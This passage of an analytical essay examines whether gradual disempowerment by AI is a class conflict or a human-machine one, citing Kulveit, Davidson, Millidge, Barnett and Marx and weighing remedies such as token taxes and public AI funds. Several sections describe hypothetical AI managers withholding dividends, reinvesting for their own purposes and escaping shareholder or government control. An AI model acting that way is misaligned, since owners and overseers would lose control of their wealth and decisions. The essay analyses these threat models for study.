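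Davidson asked why officials would not notice the first of these outcomes coming and change the AI's instructions. He also asked why AI that served the state would abandon the state's official purposes, which include protecting its people. Kulveit's second alternative, a dictator with obedient machines, doesn't support his argument because it is an example of the concentration of power that Davidson predicts.

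The history of the monarchy is also weaker support than it looks. A commenter objected that kings did not lose their powers smoothly. The English beheaded Charles I and overthrew James II, the French beheaded Louis XVI, and later British monarchs gave up their remaining powers with those examples in mind. The commenter concluded that the equivalent for AI would be a violent takeover in some countries followed by surrender in others. The comparison is also weak because the king's revenue passed to Parliament, so other people still controlled it.

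Another coauthor of the paper offered a more direct answer, in which people give up power knowingly. Someone might accept a bargain to be rich and powerful for the next hundred years and then let AI take over. Once some people accept it, those who refuse fall behind and have to accept it too if they want any influence. Even well-aligned AI would carry out such a bargain, so this answer meets Davidson's challenge better than the example of the king. But the owners would first have a century of power, during which most other people would lose theirs.

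Part of the dispute is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit calls AI aligned if it does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts between those wants tolerably well, and he thinks gradual disempowerment could happen with such AI. He agrees that it could not happen if "aligned" meant carrying out what humanity as a whole would want after reflection. Davidson says he disagrees even under Kulveit's definition, so clearer terms would not settle the whole dispute.

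Davidson also tried to build the best case against his own view. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, all selling AI that does not seek power but pursues some aims of its own. To keep up, each person has to use AI that devotes over 99 percent of its output to those aims. People come to believe that this is harmless and stop wanting to hear otherwise. He found this case coherent and more persuasive than he had expected. But it depends on partly misaligned AI, and he doubts that the misalignment would last, since people could set millions of AI researchers to work on fixing it.

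### The landowners who missed the Industrial Revolution

Beren Millidge's essay *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), which predates the paper, makes the fullest argument that owners will lose too. Millidge responds to a hope he often hears, that humans will own all the capital in an AI economy and live as rentiers on its output. His counterexample is the landed aristocracy, which owned most of the capital and ran the government before the Industrial Revolution. Industry needed enormous investment, so the landowners should have been in a perfect position to dominate it, but within 100 to 200 years they had become minor or irrelevant figures.

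Millidge gives five reasons why owners lose their position when the economy changes.

1. The valuable kind of capital changes. Land gave way to factories, and shares in today's companies may give way to computing power or to AI systems themselves.
2. Owners cannot spread their money over everything new. An index fund buys established companies, while much of the growth comes from new ones that outsiders cannot easily buy into.
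3. Owners cannot charge newcomers the full value of what they lend or rent to them. A landlord who knew how much grain a field would yield could take nearly all the surplus as rent, but he could not tell how much profit a factory would make there.
4. Fast growth dilutes old wealth, because newcomers create much of the new wealth and keep some of it.
5. Owners control less than they appear to, since managers know far more about a company than its shareholders do.

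David Duvenaud uses the same precedent in his interview with Wiblin. The English aristocracy had land and political connections, knew many of the entrepreneurs and could see industrialization happening, yet mostly did not share in the new wealth. He believes they ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms. Millidge is more optimistic and thinks many of their descendants live at least as well as they would have without industrialization.

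Readers of a later copy of Millidge's essay disputed whether the aristocracy had lost at all. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another replied that this counts only the survivors. Eighteenth-century Europe had perhaps 3 to 4 million nobles, or about 2 percent of its population, and far fewer than 2 percent of Europeans now live on rent from inherited estates. The reply is reasonable but overstates the fall, since many nobles in Poland and Spain had little land to lose.

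English landowners also declined more slowly than the comparison suggests. In the 1870s, a century after the first cotton mills, some 7,000 families still owned about four-fifths of the land in the British Isles. Landowners had profited from the coal under their land and the cities built on it. Their worst losses came later, when cheap American grain lowered farm rents and governments elected by more voters taxed large inheritances. Much of the damage that Millidge attributes to economic change therefore had political causes.

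The precedent does show that owning the old kind of capital does not guarantee a share of the new kind. But the landowners lost ground to other people (manufacturers, bankers and voters). Marx and Engels similarly describe the owners of industry pushing aside the feudal landowners in the *Communist Manifesto*. One class displaced another, so by itself the precedent supports the extension reading. Steam engines could not own factories, so Millidge's argument applies to owners as humans only if AI systems differ in this respect and can keep the new wealth themselves.

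### Wealth that escapes its owners

Millidge's fourth reason is that existing owners lose some of their share to newcomers in each round of growth. If they lose 1 percent of it each time, they keep about 90 percent after ten rounds and 37 percent after a hundred. He thinks the actual loss is much greater, because established owners probably capture less than half of the value that a growing economy creates. Faster growth also shortens each round, so the losses add up sooner.

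A difference in growth rates has the same effect. Suppose humans control 95 percent of all wealth at the start, and AI systems run the other 5 percent for their own purposes. The wealth humans control grows by 5 percent a year, and the wealth AI systems run grows by 15 percent.

| Years | Wealth under human control | Wealth that AI runs for itself | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 5 | 95% |
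| 10 | 155 | 20 | 88% |
| 20 | 252 | 82 | 75% |
| 30 | 411 | 331 | 55% |
| 40 | 669 | 1,339 | 33% |

Humans lose their majority after about 32 years, but they become seven times richer in 40 years. Millidge expects something like this and thinks nearly everyone could live in great abundance while the human share of the economy shrinks toward zero.

The growth rates matter less than the words "for its own purposes". If the fast-growing wealth belonged to people who could collect the proceeds, both columns would be human wealth and the human share would stay at 100 percent. Even if people could take out only 10 of the 15 percentage points of growth each year, the wealth that AI ran would grow no faster than theirs, and their share would never fall below 95 percent.

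The gap between the growth rates depends on the same assumption. In the forum discussion of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, Ian Turner asked whether humans could get as good a return on their capital as AI systems would, given that AI should be better at managing it. They could if the AI worked for them, because AI that can earn 15 percent for itself can earn 15 percent for a client. One reader of Millidge's essay made this point about the aristocracy. If the aristocrats had held some percentage of the capital, and the same percentage of industrialists and workers had been fully dedicated to enriching them, the aristocrats would have kept their share of everything that followed.

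So the argument that owners lose depends on wealth passing out of their ownership, which could happen in several ways. The simplest is for the law to let AI systems own property, which it does not do now. Davidson sees no competitive pressure toward this, since a person can let AI make money unsupervised, as fast as possible, and still own the result. Millidge himself writes that companies have little direct economic reason to build AI that acts independently over long periods rather than AI that follows instructions. He expects independent systems to come from mistakes, from hostile people, or from companies that grant a little more autonomy each year.

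People could also lose control of their wealth while still owning it on paper. Shareholders already find it hard to control managers, and AI managers would be faster, better informed and harder to follow. An AI company might put all its profits into new data centers every year, always with a plausible business case, and never pay a dividend. One of Davidson's critics argued that AI systems could in this way blur the line between spending on themselves and investing for their owners, which would make them hard to tax. Davidson called the idea distinctive and interesting. This would happen only if the managers favored their own interests over the shareholders', so it is a kind of misalignment, though a milder one than the kind familiar from films.

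Owners, too, could lose their wealth to force or law. Duvenaud worries about a few humans owning a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times the size of today's while producing nothing and not understanding what it is doing. He compares them to a useless head of state and is not sure anyone would keep respecting their property. He admits this is one of the vaguer parts of his account, and that people might collect a small rent forever.

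Some of the obstacles that Millidge describes create a divide among humans before they create one between humans and AI. A commenter who answered Davidson on Kulveit's behalf noted that most people in the United States and Canada could not legally invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their AI advisers were. (Anthropic has since filed to go public.) Another participant replied that such rules would exclude AI systems at least as strictly. The people who gain are the wealthy investors whom the law allows to invest.

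The same is true of insecure property. A worker whose savings are stolen can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses her pension may go hungry. Once wages end, everyone depends on what they own, as the pensioner does, though a large owner can lose far more than a small one before her survival is at risk.

### Whether a group's decline is bad

Kulveit and colleagues treat the loss of human influence as a catastrophe. Matthew Barnett disagreed when they posted a summary of their paper on a forum in January 2025. Barnett, who later cofounded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, also used the aristocracy as an example, but to argue that a group's loss of power need not be a catastrophe. He argued that industry reduced the aristocracy's power and hardly anyone regrets it. Individual aristocrats did not necessarily live worse, since the economy was growing, and most other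 people gained.

Barnett thinks humans could be in the aristocrats' position. Humans and AI systems with different goals could both gain from trading with each other. AI systems might also be moral patients, beings whose interests count for their own sake. If so, he argues, they deserve the chance to pursue their own aims lawfully and peacefully, as grown children do, and a flourishing AI civilization could be worth having even if humans had little power in it.

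He had made a related complaint in April 2024 about another paper, *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*. He wrote that its definition of disempowerment was too vague to distinguish worse outcomes from a world in which humans received less than 1 percent of all income but lived very well. The distinction Kulveit and colleagues drew the following year between relative and absolute disempowerment addresses much of this complaint.

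Turner asked what humans would have to trade if machines did almost everything better. Barnett answered that they would have property, and that retirees already live comfortably on savings, investments and government payments. Barnett also argued that the law would protect humans, noting that most people today do not live in fear of the rest of society, even though any individual is helpless against it. Turner was not persuaded, and asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their habitats.

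Barnett's comparison with an individual is stronger than Turner suggests, because AI systems that traded with one another might want property law for their own protection. But the law protects a weak person today partly because nearly everyone else is weak in the same way and wants the same protection. AI systems could write rules that suited them and excluded humans, as settlers wrote rules that excluded the peoples whose land they took.

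Other critics objected to Barnett's ethics. When a commenter made nearly the same argument under Millidge's essay, a second commenter asked whether this meant surrendering in advance to whoever takes over and, if so, whether he could have all of the first commenter's possessions. His objection was that people who learn to value the welfare of whoever wins will be content with any outcome. The objection has some force, but Barnett could reply that he cares about AI systems because they may have interests of their own, which would be a reason to care about them even if they lost.

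Duvenaud's answer to Wiblin is more useful. He allows that future beings might deserve more than humans do, but thinks it would be very surprising if the best future for them required existing people to suffer or die. Humans who keep control can still create an AI civilization if they decide it is worth creating, whereas losing control to competition may produce beings that value only growth, which almost nobody would have chosen. Wiblin observed that something could be valuable even if no human endorsed it. Duvenaud regarded that as a strange corner case, but it is close to the main question for anyone who thinks AI systems may soon have experiences that matter morally.

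Barnett, Millidge and Duvenaud all compare humans as a whole to aristocrats, which is the wrong comparison for most people. The aristocrats had estates to live on while their power declined. Most people are more like the handloom weavers, who had only their work. Power looms ruined many of them within a generation. Barnett's retirees also have something to live on, either savings or a government that pays them. In the economy of ten people, he is right that automation need not make the owner worse off, but this doesn't apply to the other nine, who own nothing.

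### When "humanity" is the right word

The two examples describe different losses, but one could follow the other. The table below shows them in sequence, assuming that income is proportional to wealth and that AI systems begin to build up their own wealth only after wages have ended.

| Share of all income | Before automation | After wages end | 40 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner | 42% | 90% | 30% |
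| The other nine together | 58% | 10% | 3% |
| AI systems | 0% | 0% | 67% |

The nine lose 48 percentage points to the owner and only about 7 to AI. The owner gains a lot at first, then loses two-thirds of her share. By the end, it would be accurate to say that humanity had lost control of the economy. Saying so at the middle stage would be false, and readers would miss that nine people had lost most of their income while the tenth had become four times richer.

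If human wealth grew by 5 percent a year, each of the nine would regain their original income after about 22 years, provided they could live on less until then. If they had to sell shares to eat, the owner would probably buy them, and the gap between her and the nine would widen before AI had taken anything from her.

The word "humanity" is accurate when even the best-placed people are losing control. This would happen if AI systems held wealth or made decisions that no shareholder, president or general could reverse, or if machines took so much land and energy that even the richest people could not buy enough of either. The philosopher Bales argues in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that the most radical kinds of human disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, and that no one has yet done the work needed to show that they are likely. AI could cause ordinary unemployment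 while being much less powerful.

Saying that "humanity" loses power is misleading when AI only changes which humans other people depend on. Some people gain power when wages fall as a share of income, when the public can't buy shares in AI companies, or when a government no longer needs its citizens' taxes. Those people have a reason to talk about a danger to humanity, because it seems to put them on the same side as everyone else.

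The owner and the nine may be on the same side about keeping AI from holding wealth for itself. She has as much reason as they do to prevent it, and more to lose if it happens. But she has no such reason to object to the end of wages, which raised her income from 42 to 180. People who want her help against AI holding wealth will have to decide how much to say about the earlier loss of wages.

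## Who or what gains: owners, competition or machines

A bank might replace its loan officers with AI because its shareholders want the savings on wages. Or its managers might prefer to keep the staff but fear rivals with lower costs. In the future, AI systems might make the decision themselves and spend the savings on more computers for their own use. The loan officers lose their jobs in all three cases, but the cause is the owners in the first, competition in the second and the AI systems in the third.

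Accounts of gradual disempowerment differ on who or what is responsible. One answer is identifiable people, such as owners who replace workers with AI and officials who do the same with soldiers. Another is competition, which forces those people to act this way whatever they prefer. A third is AI systems, if they come to hold resources that no person can take back. Critics of capitalism have long blamed both owners and competition. Only the third answer would clearly replace class conflict with a conflict between humans and AI systems.

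### Competition as the cause, machines as the beneficiary

Kulveit and colleagues attribute the process mainly to competition. They argue that people could lose influence "simply by individuals and institutions following their local incentives", even if no AI system seeks power. A company that insists on human approval for every decision would lose ground to rivals that let AI choose investments and suppliers. Employers pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for people but not for software. Once firms and workers expect AI to take over a task, they spend less on learning it, which makes people less useful and AI more attractive.

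In this account, owners and officials mostly respond to incentives. AI companies resist regulation to protect future profits, and governments race one another. A ruler may prefer software to officials who take bribes or build a following. Kulveit and colleagues observe that the existing debate often concerns power passing to a small group of humans. They also raise the possibility that much power may be "effectively handed over to AI systems, at the expense of humans", and add that some AI systems may in effect own themselves.

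*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that competition leads people to give up power and that machines may end up with it. Many Marxists would agree about the role of competition but not that machines would gain the power. The step from competition to machine power is the weakest part of the argument because, as Davidson objected, a firm's owners could still collect the profits.

The same difficulty affects the "production web", which Kulveit and colleagues take from the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell. In this scenario, automated companies trade with one another because it is faster, until together they no longer need human customers. A mine might supply a chipmaker, which supplies a robot maker, which supplies the mine. But each company could still have human shareholders who demand dividends.

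### Marx on owners as parts of a system

Blaming competition has a close precedent in Marx, though a socialist might suspect that it excuses the owners. In the 1867 preface to *Capital*, Marx treats individuals only as "personifications of economic categories". He adds that his approach gives less basis than any other for holding individuals responsible for the social relations that have made them what they are.

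Later in the book, Marx compares the capitalist with a miser, who piles up wealth because he has a passion for it. A capitalist may have the same passion, but competition would make him accumulate even without it, because he has to keep expanding his capital to preserve it. Suppose two mill owners make the same profit each year. One spends it all on his house. The other buys faster looms and can then sell cloth for less, and after some years the first may have no mill left. Marx mocked the economists of his day for seeing the worker as a machine for producing surplus value and the capitalist as a machine for turning it into more capital.

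Marx thought that capitalists still gained personally. As their fortunes grew, they developed a taste for pleasure, and some display of luxury became a business necessity because it helped them get credit. Competition explains much of what a mill owner does, including buying looms, but he receives the profits because he owns the mill, and he can usually afford a house as well.

Marx wrote that the prospect of the "final depopulation of the human race" affects capital in practice as little as the possibility that the earth will fall into the sun. He compared capitalists to speculators in a stock swindle, who all know a crash is coming but hope to take their money out first. The comparison fits AI executives who warn that their technology could be catastrophic but keep developing it because a rival would do so anyway.

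Marx blamed a system, but he did not neglect politics. Capital disregards the worker's health, he wrote, "unless under compulsion from society", and he described at length how factory workers helped win the Ten Hours Act of 1847. Their allies included Tories who wanted revenge on the manufacturers for the repeal of tariffs on grain. When the factory inspector Leonard Horner questioned workers in Lancashire, about 70 percent favored a ten-hour day, although employers had cut their wages. A theory of impersonal forces can therefore include the organized opposition that Jedlička found missing from gradual disempowerment.

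Kulveit and colleagues also worry about competition between states, which can occur without capitalism. The Soviet Union had no private shareholders, but its rivalry with the United States still drove it to develop dangerous weapons, including anthrax, which leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people. Marx's theory explains why firms feel compelled to adopt AI better than it explains why armies do.

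### The corporation as a machine

Kulveit and colleagues cite Dominic Leggett's *Feeding the Beast* (2021), which applies warnings about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to corporate capitalism. Leggett thought that such a dangerous machine might already exist, whereas researchers usually assume it is still some years away. Leggett lists three of the warnings. The machine might have goals incompatible with human survival, as in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that uses up the whole planet to make paperclips. It might neglect human life while preserving itself, or it might learn to predict and control human decisions.

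In a passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, he describes corporations as "machines that enforce a singleness of purpose". He considers them far better than individual capitalists at earning a return. They have many of a person's legal rights, including in the United States the right to fund political activity, but no conscience. Where regulation is weak, he argues, the law may oblige them to harm people if shareholders benefit. This last claim is too strong, at least for the United States, where courts give directors wide discretion over how to serve a company's interests.

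If a corporation is already a machine in Leggett's sense, then workers who oppose their employer are also humans in conflict with a machine, and the two readings describe the same conflict. But today's corporations act through people. A clerk can leak a plan to dump waste in a river, and a director who lives downstream can vote against it. AI could replace these people while keeping the corporation's single purpose, so Leggett's comparison also helps show what AI would add.

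The science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in 2017 that the real danger was runaway capitalism rather than AI. The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018). He agreed that capitalism and a runaway AI both pursue one goal and ignore everything else people value, but he saw this as part of a more general pattern, since evolution favors reproduction and politics favors electability just as relentlessly. The resemblance is informative, but it can't show that only one of the two dangers is real.

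O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, blame the pursuit of endless economic growth, arguing that an economy with that goal is unlikely to produce AI that serves human wellbeing. They quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who expects rich people to use AI to replace workers and says, "That's not AI's fault, that is the capitalist system". Hinton also warns that AI could take control from humans, so he evidently sees no contradiction between that fear and blaming capitalism for unemployment.

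Marx would probably have found this explanation incomplete. A society that has chosen growth as a goal can choose another, but if competition forces firms to expand, its people also have to change the conditions under which firms compete.

### An AI share of GDP

Economists usually divide the income from a country's production, measured by gross domestic product (GDP), between labor and capital. In the United States, labor's share has stayed at around 60 percent for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking a separate AI share of GDP to measure how much influence people are losing.

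Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, with 60 going to wages and 40 to capital. AI then takes over much of the work. Total income stays the same, but wages fall to 20 and capital receives 80, including 50 from work done by AI. On one interpretation of the proposal, a statistician would report 20 for labor, 30 for capital and 50 for AI.

A critic of capitalism would count all 80 as capital. The owners of the programs, chips and data centers collect what these earn, just as a farmer collects what a tractor earns, and GDP statistics don't report a separate share for tractors. Marx wrote that machinery confronts the worker "in the shape of capital". Calling the 50 "AI's share" would hide the fact that it goes to the owners.

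The figure could still be useful because it would show how far production had stopped depending on people, which is what the dependence claim is about, though it would not show who gained.

AI would need a third category if it received income that no human could collect or redirect. Suppose that, out of 50 in profit, shareholders take 30 as dividends and AI managers reinvest 20. Shareholders could stop 15 of those 20 at the next annual meeting. The remaining 5 goes to systems that buy their own chips and electricity and that no shareholder, court or government can overrule. A critic of capitalism would have good reason to count those 5 separately, and would have to do the same with any income the law allowed AI to own. If machines ever became wage workers, as some Marxists have imagined, their pay would belong in this category too.

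Kulveit and colleagues also suggest measuring how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much it spends without supervision. These measures come closer to showing a loss of control, but they could exaggerate it. A saver with an index fund, for example, doesn't supervise the fund's purchases but can sell her holding whenever she likes. Measuring how much AI spending people could still stop would be harder but more informative.

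### Whether the machine framing hides political choices

Butterick describes two frames for the risks of AI. In the first, AI is a new technology, and people ask what it can do that earlier technologies could not, such as help criminals hack computers on a new scale. In the second, AI is a capitalist instrument that amplifies centuries-old trends. He accepts both frames but thinks AI's effects on work and wealth belong in the second. He argues that owners of a new technology usually prefer the first because it leaves out history that might spoil their marketing.

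He supports this with Marx's remark about the Luddites, the English workers who broke textile machines in the 1810s. Marx wrote that workers needed time to learn to distinguish "between machinery and its employment by capital". On this view, people who fear AI itself are repeating the Luddites' mistake. Marx also cites an account that the mayor of Danzig, fearing in the sixteenth century that a new ribbon loom would put many people out of work, had its inventor secretly killed. The senate of Hamburg later had such a loom burned in public, but the looms still spread.

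The remark is unfair to the Luddites. In Nottinghamshire, they mostly broke the knitting frames of employers who had cut pay or made shoddy stockings, and they often spared other employers' frames. Weavers and knitters, who could barely organize legally, broke machines to put pressure on the owners. Their example suggests that people can oppose a particular use of a machine without thinking the machine itself is their opponent.

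Marx didn't regard machines as neutral. In the same chapter he calls machinery the most powerful weapon for suppressing strikes and says that in a factory the instruments of labor employ the worker. He attributes this apparent conflict between humans and machines to the owner's power over both.

A particular case makes it easier to judge the charge that talk of humans and machines hides political choices. Butterick retells Winner's history of the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California, Davis, developed in the 1950s. Only large growers could afford it. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and about 32,000 jobs disappeared. Describing this as machines replacing farmworkers is accurate but leaves out the university that developed the harvester and the growers who bought it. Small growers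 lost too, so owning a farm was not enough to gain from the machine.

*Whose Singularity?* (Davis, 2021) makes the broader charge that the development of AI helps establish the business corporation as the main authority in society. It examines corporate stories about the Singularity, a predicted moment when AI surpasses people and progress escapes their control. A public that believes machines will inevitably take over has less reason to ask who gave a company permission to build them.

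Butterick also gives evidence that identifiable owners are already gaining. Early in 2026, a technology company cut 40 percent of its staff and attributed the decision to AI, and its stock rose by nearly 25 percent. He adds that American productivity has grown by 74.4 percent since 1973 and wages by only 9.2 percent, with most of the difference going to business owners.

The wage figures are weaker evidence than the stock price. If owners had taken most of the difference, labor's share of GDP should have fallen a long way, but Kulveit and colleagues describe it as remarkably stable. This is probably because the 9.2 percent figure covers the hourly pay of ordinary workers, while labor's share also includes the salaries of executives and professionals. Those salaries rose much faster, so some of what ordinary workers missed went to other employees.

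The best reply to the charge is that people can start something they later cannot control. In 1859, the landowner Thomas Austin released about two dozen rabbits on his estate in Australia so that he could shoot them. It was clear who was responsible and what class he belonged to. Within a few decades, rabbits had spread across much of the continent. No landowner could remove them by then, and taking away Austin's estate would not have solved the problem, though farmers still argued over who should pay for fences.

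Butterick accepts part of this. He cites Stuart Russell's comparison of humans to gorillas, whose ancestors gave rise to humans and whose survival now depends on what humans do. Butterick concludes that people may be unable to predict or control AI's gravest effects even though they are inventing it. His essay also opens with the Colorado River cutting the Grand Canyon without anyone intending it, an image that fits poorly with an argument about the people responsible for AI.

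Some people might let AI escape on purpose. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI with rewards), said in 2023 that "we should not resist succession" by AI. If the head of an AI company acted on that view, an analysis of class power could explain why one person could make the decision, but the gains might still go to machines.

Political choices about a technology matter most before it has spread. Winner, whom Butterick follows, warned that such choices become hard to change once people have invested money and formed habits around them. People who fear that machines will escape human control therefore have a particular reason to ask who is deciding to build them and who profits, since the people building them can still decide differently.

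### A board that hands its investment decisions to AI

In *Automate the C-Suite*, published in The Ideas Letter, the literary scholar Leif Weatherby argues that the logic of capitalism now points toward replacing executives and boards of directors. He cites a report in *Harvard Business Review* suggesting that AI could do part of a board's work because it can absorb a great deal of information and has no personal ambitions. He also describes an experiment in which Anthropic let a version of its model Claude run a vending machine. Claude ordered a live fish, gave away a PlayStation and lost money, and a second AI acting as its chief executive apparently didn't help. Models have improved a great deal since then.

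Weatherby believes that automation makes "the wealth class itself" unnecessary, although he doubts that it will abolish chief executives. But he conflates owners with executives. Shareholders who replace an executive with software still own the company, and they save the executive's salary. Who gains from an automated board depends on what the shareholders can still do.

Suppose a manufacturing company has capital of 1,000 and earns 6 percent a year, or 60, when its directors choose the investments. The board lets AI make the decisions, and the return rises to 10 percent, or 100. The shareholders could restore the old arrangement at any time by giving up the extra 40. If they vote for a larger dividend, the AI pays it. Here the owners gain, and the AI is their tool. When it closes a factory, the workers' dispute is with the shareholders, even if no shareholder had heard of the factory.

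Now suppose rival companies can do the same. The table shows what this company earns, depending on who makes the decisions.

| | Rivals' directors decide | Rivals' AI decides |
|---|---|---|
| This company's directors decide | 6% | 2% |
| This company's AI decides | 10% | 6% |

If a company's return is 4 percentage points higher when AI makes its decisions, whatever its rivals do, every board will adopt AI. Competition then lowers prices until all the companies earn 6 percent again. The owners have the same income as before and less control over their companies. Any board can still take the decisions back, but its company's return would fall to 2 percent, and shareholders would probably sell their shares or replace the directors.

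Competition compels the owners here, but it can't receive the gains. Customers gain from the lower prices if they still have incomes, and the company that supplies the AI may gain more. If it has few competitors and charges each client 2 percent of its capital a year, the clients' return falls to 4 percent, which is still better than a return of 2 percent. Butterick calls AI a "poisoned chalice" for such clients, because whatever a firm can automate, its rivals can automate too. He expects AI companies to take over many of their customers' businesses. Some owners would then lose to other owners, as the small tomato growers did.

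In the last situation, the shareholders can't take the decisions back. They vote for a dividend but receive no money, because the AI controls the accounts and the contracts, and the employees who knew how to run the company have left. The AI keeps reinvesting at an annual return of 10 percent, so the company's capital doubles in a little over seven years, and the shareholders appear twice as rich. But a share that will never bring its owner money or influence is worth very little. A share price far below the value of the company's assets could therefore be an early sign that owners are losing control, although share prices also fall for many other reasons.

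The shareholders should check whether a person is still in control before concluding that machines have gained. If an executive at the AI supplier holds the passwords, she is the real owner, and the shareholders have lost their company to another human. If there is no such person, the AI controls the company's wealth, but it gains only if it has interests that the wealth can serve. A system that builds warehouses because of an old instruction may not benefit from them. In that case, the shareholders and the dismissed workers have both lost without anyone gaining.

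Of the three situations, only this one is well described as a conflict between humans and machines. Even here, the workers and the shareholders have different histories, because the shareholders chose to hand over the decisions and profited from it for a while.

A company could pass through all three situations without anyone noticing. In its first year with AI, the board could easily reverse its decision to use it. After five years, the company would lose business to rivals if it did so, and after ten, nobody at the company might know how to make the decisions without AI. A board satisfied with a good return has little reason to test whether it can still take control.

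## Remedies through organization, taxation and ownership

A conflict between classes calls for remedies that change what owners may do with AI, what they pay, or who the owners are. Unions and left-wing parties have tried all three, usually while employers and governments still needed the people making the demands. Full automation would end that need, so a remedy also has to leave people with another source of power.

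### Bargaining over AI at work

Union contracts on automation mostly make replacing workers slower or more expensive. Under contracts that Las Vegas hotel workers won in 2023, members who lose their jobs to new technology receive $2,000 for every year worked. A cook with ten years' service would get $20,000. If a machine saves the hotel $40,000 a year in wages, the hotel recovers the payment in six months, so the payment helps the cook but does little to protect the job.

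Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts, who can stop much of the country's trade, won a stronger term. After a three-day strike in October 2024, they got a contract that bars fully automated port equipment until September 2030. Employers bear the cost of such a ban and pass some of it on to shippers and shoppers. But if by 2030 employers can keep the ports running during a strike, the dockworkers will have little leverage to renew the ban.

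Laws can last longer than contracts, but some also tie workers' power to the number of workers. In Germany, employees elect half of the supervisory board at companies with more than 2,000 employees, although the shareholders' side can usually break a tie. They elect a third of the board at companies with 500 to 2,000 employees, and usually nobody at smaller ones. If a company cut its staff from 8,000 to 400, it could keep its factories and profits, but its workers would lose every seat. To preserve their influence, the law would have to base the seats on something other than headcount, such as revenue, and specify who should fill them.

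### A tax on tokens

Governments also lose tax revenue when AI replaces workers. Butterick points out that in 2023 the United States raised 48 percent of its revenue from income taxes and 36 percent from payroll taxes. A tax on AI could replace some of the lost revenue and fund an income for people without wages.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on the use of AI models. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, that a model reads or produces, and AI companies commonly bill by the token. At a rate of 10 percent, a company that billed a customer $1,000 would owe the government $100. The customer's country would collect the tax, so a country with no AI companies would get some revenue, and a company could not avoid the tax by moving its profits or its computers abroad.

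A company could still lie about how many tokens it had sold. Irwin and colleagues want cloud companies, whose computers run many of the models, to check the count against their own records. If that failed, the cloud company would charge a standard amount for each type of model, an idea they take from Norway. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model from the inside. Irwin and colleagues concede that nobody has yet made the first two methods work, so a tax introduced now would need the inspections, which companies have most reason to resist. A firm could also avoid all these checks by running a downloaded model on its own computers, unless governments tracked advanced chips.

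The choice of who pays is a more serious weakness. Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption and exempt AI that businesses buy for their own use. A firm that spent $1 million a year on AI to replace its accountants would pay no tax on it, while someone with a $20 chatbot subscription would pay $2 in tax. This exemption works against their aim of removing the tax advantage that employers now gain by choosing software over people.

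Economists often recommend exempting what businesses buy, because taxing it distorts how firms produce. A general sales tax can exempt these purchases and still tax the goods that the firm sells, but a tax on consumers' tokens does not cover those goods. Extending the token tax to businesses would raise more money and slow the replacement of workers, but it would also discourage some investment.

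### Taxing machines instead of software

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare the token tax with other ways of sharing the gains. They assume that production needs both physical capital, including chips and robots, and cognitive work, which people or AI can do. They write output as

*Y* = *F*(*K*, *G*(*H*, *AI*)),

where *K* is physical capital, *H* is human cognitive work and *AI* is the work of AI software. As long as some essential tasks still need people, wages keep a stable share of income in the long run, because human work is the scarce ingredient. Once AI can do every essential task, labor's share falls toward zero.

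The remaining income goes to the owners of machines and the owners of software. A simplified version of the equation shows how they might divide it. Let output be *Y* = 2/(1/*K* + 1/*S*), where *S* is the cognitive work that AI does, and suppose that owners earn, for each unit of their machines or software, what one more unit would add to output.

| | Machines (*K*) | AI's work (*S*) | Output | Income from machines | Income from software |
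|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Only AI's work grows | 100 | 900 | 180 | 162 | 18 |
| Both grow | 900 | 900 | 900 | 450 | 450 |

If only the amount of work done by AI grows, copies of the software become plentiful, but the chips and robots they need do not. A 10 percent tax on software income would raise 5 units at the start and 1.8 later, while the same tax on machine income would raise 5 and then 16.2. Growiec and colleagues conclude that a token tax could reduce inequality at first, because so few people own the leading AI companies, but that in the long run it would be the least effective policy they examined.

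That conclusion depends on software growing faster than machines. Growiec and colleagues also assume that physical capital and cognitive work eventually grow at the same rate. In that case, as the last row shows, software would keep its share of income and the token tax would keep its value. Their model also leaves out monopoly. A company with the only good AI model could charge a high price for it even if copies cost little to make. Taxing chips and robots is probably safer than relying on a token tax, but the economic model does not establish this.

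The model's results on ownership are more useful for the dispute about class. Growiec and colleagues compare a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, with universal basic capital, which gives everyone a right to a share of the income from capital. In the earlier example, ten of a country's 100 people own machines that produce 1,000 units a year. If the government took everything the owners earned and divided it equally, each person would get 10 units. They would get the same amount if everyone owned an equal share of the machines.

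In the first case, the ten still own the machines. Growiec and colleagues expect the owners to hide income, move capital abroad and lobby for the payment to grow more slowly than profits. They therefore cautiously prefer universal basic capital, provided that people cannot sell their shares. They note that John Roemer proposed something similar in 1994, using coupons and mutual funds.

### Public funds and government stakes

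On June 18, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), which would put half of every large AI company into a fund owned by the public. The bill covers companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI models, data centers, AI chips or advanced robotics. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the fund, so a 10 percent stake in the company would become 5 percent. Whenever the company issued shares to anyone else, it would have to issue as many to the fund, which would stop large owners from shrinking the public's stake by giving themselves new shares.

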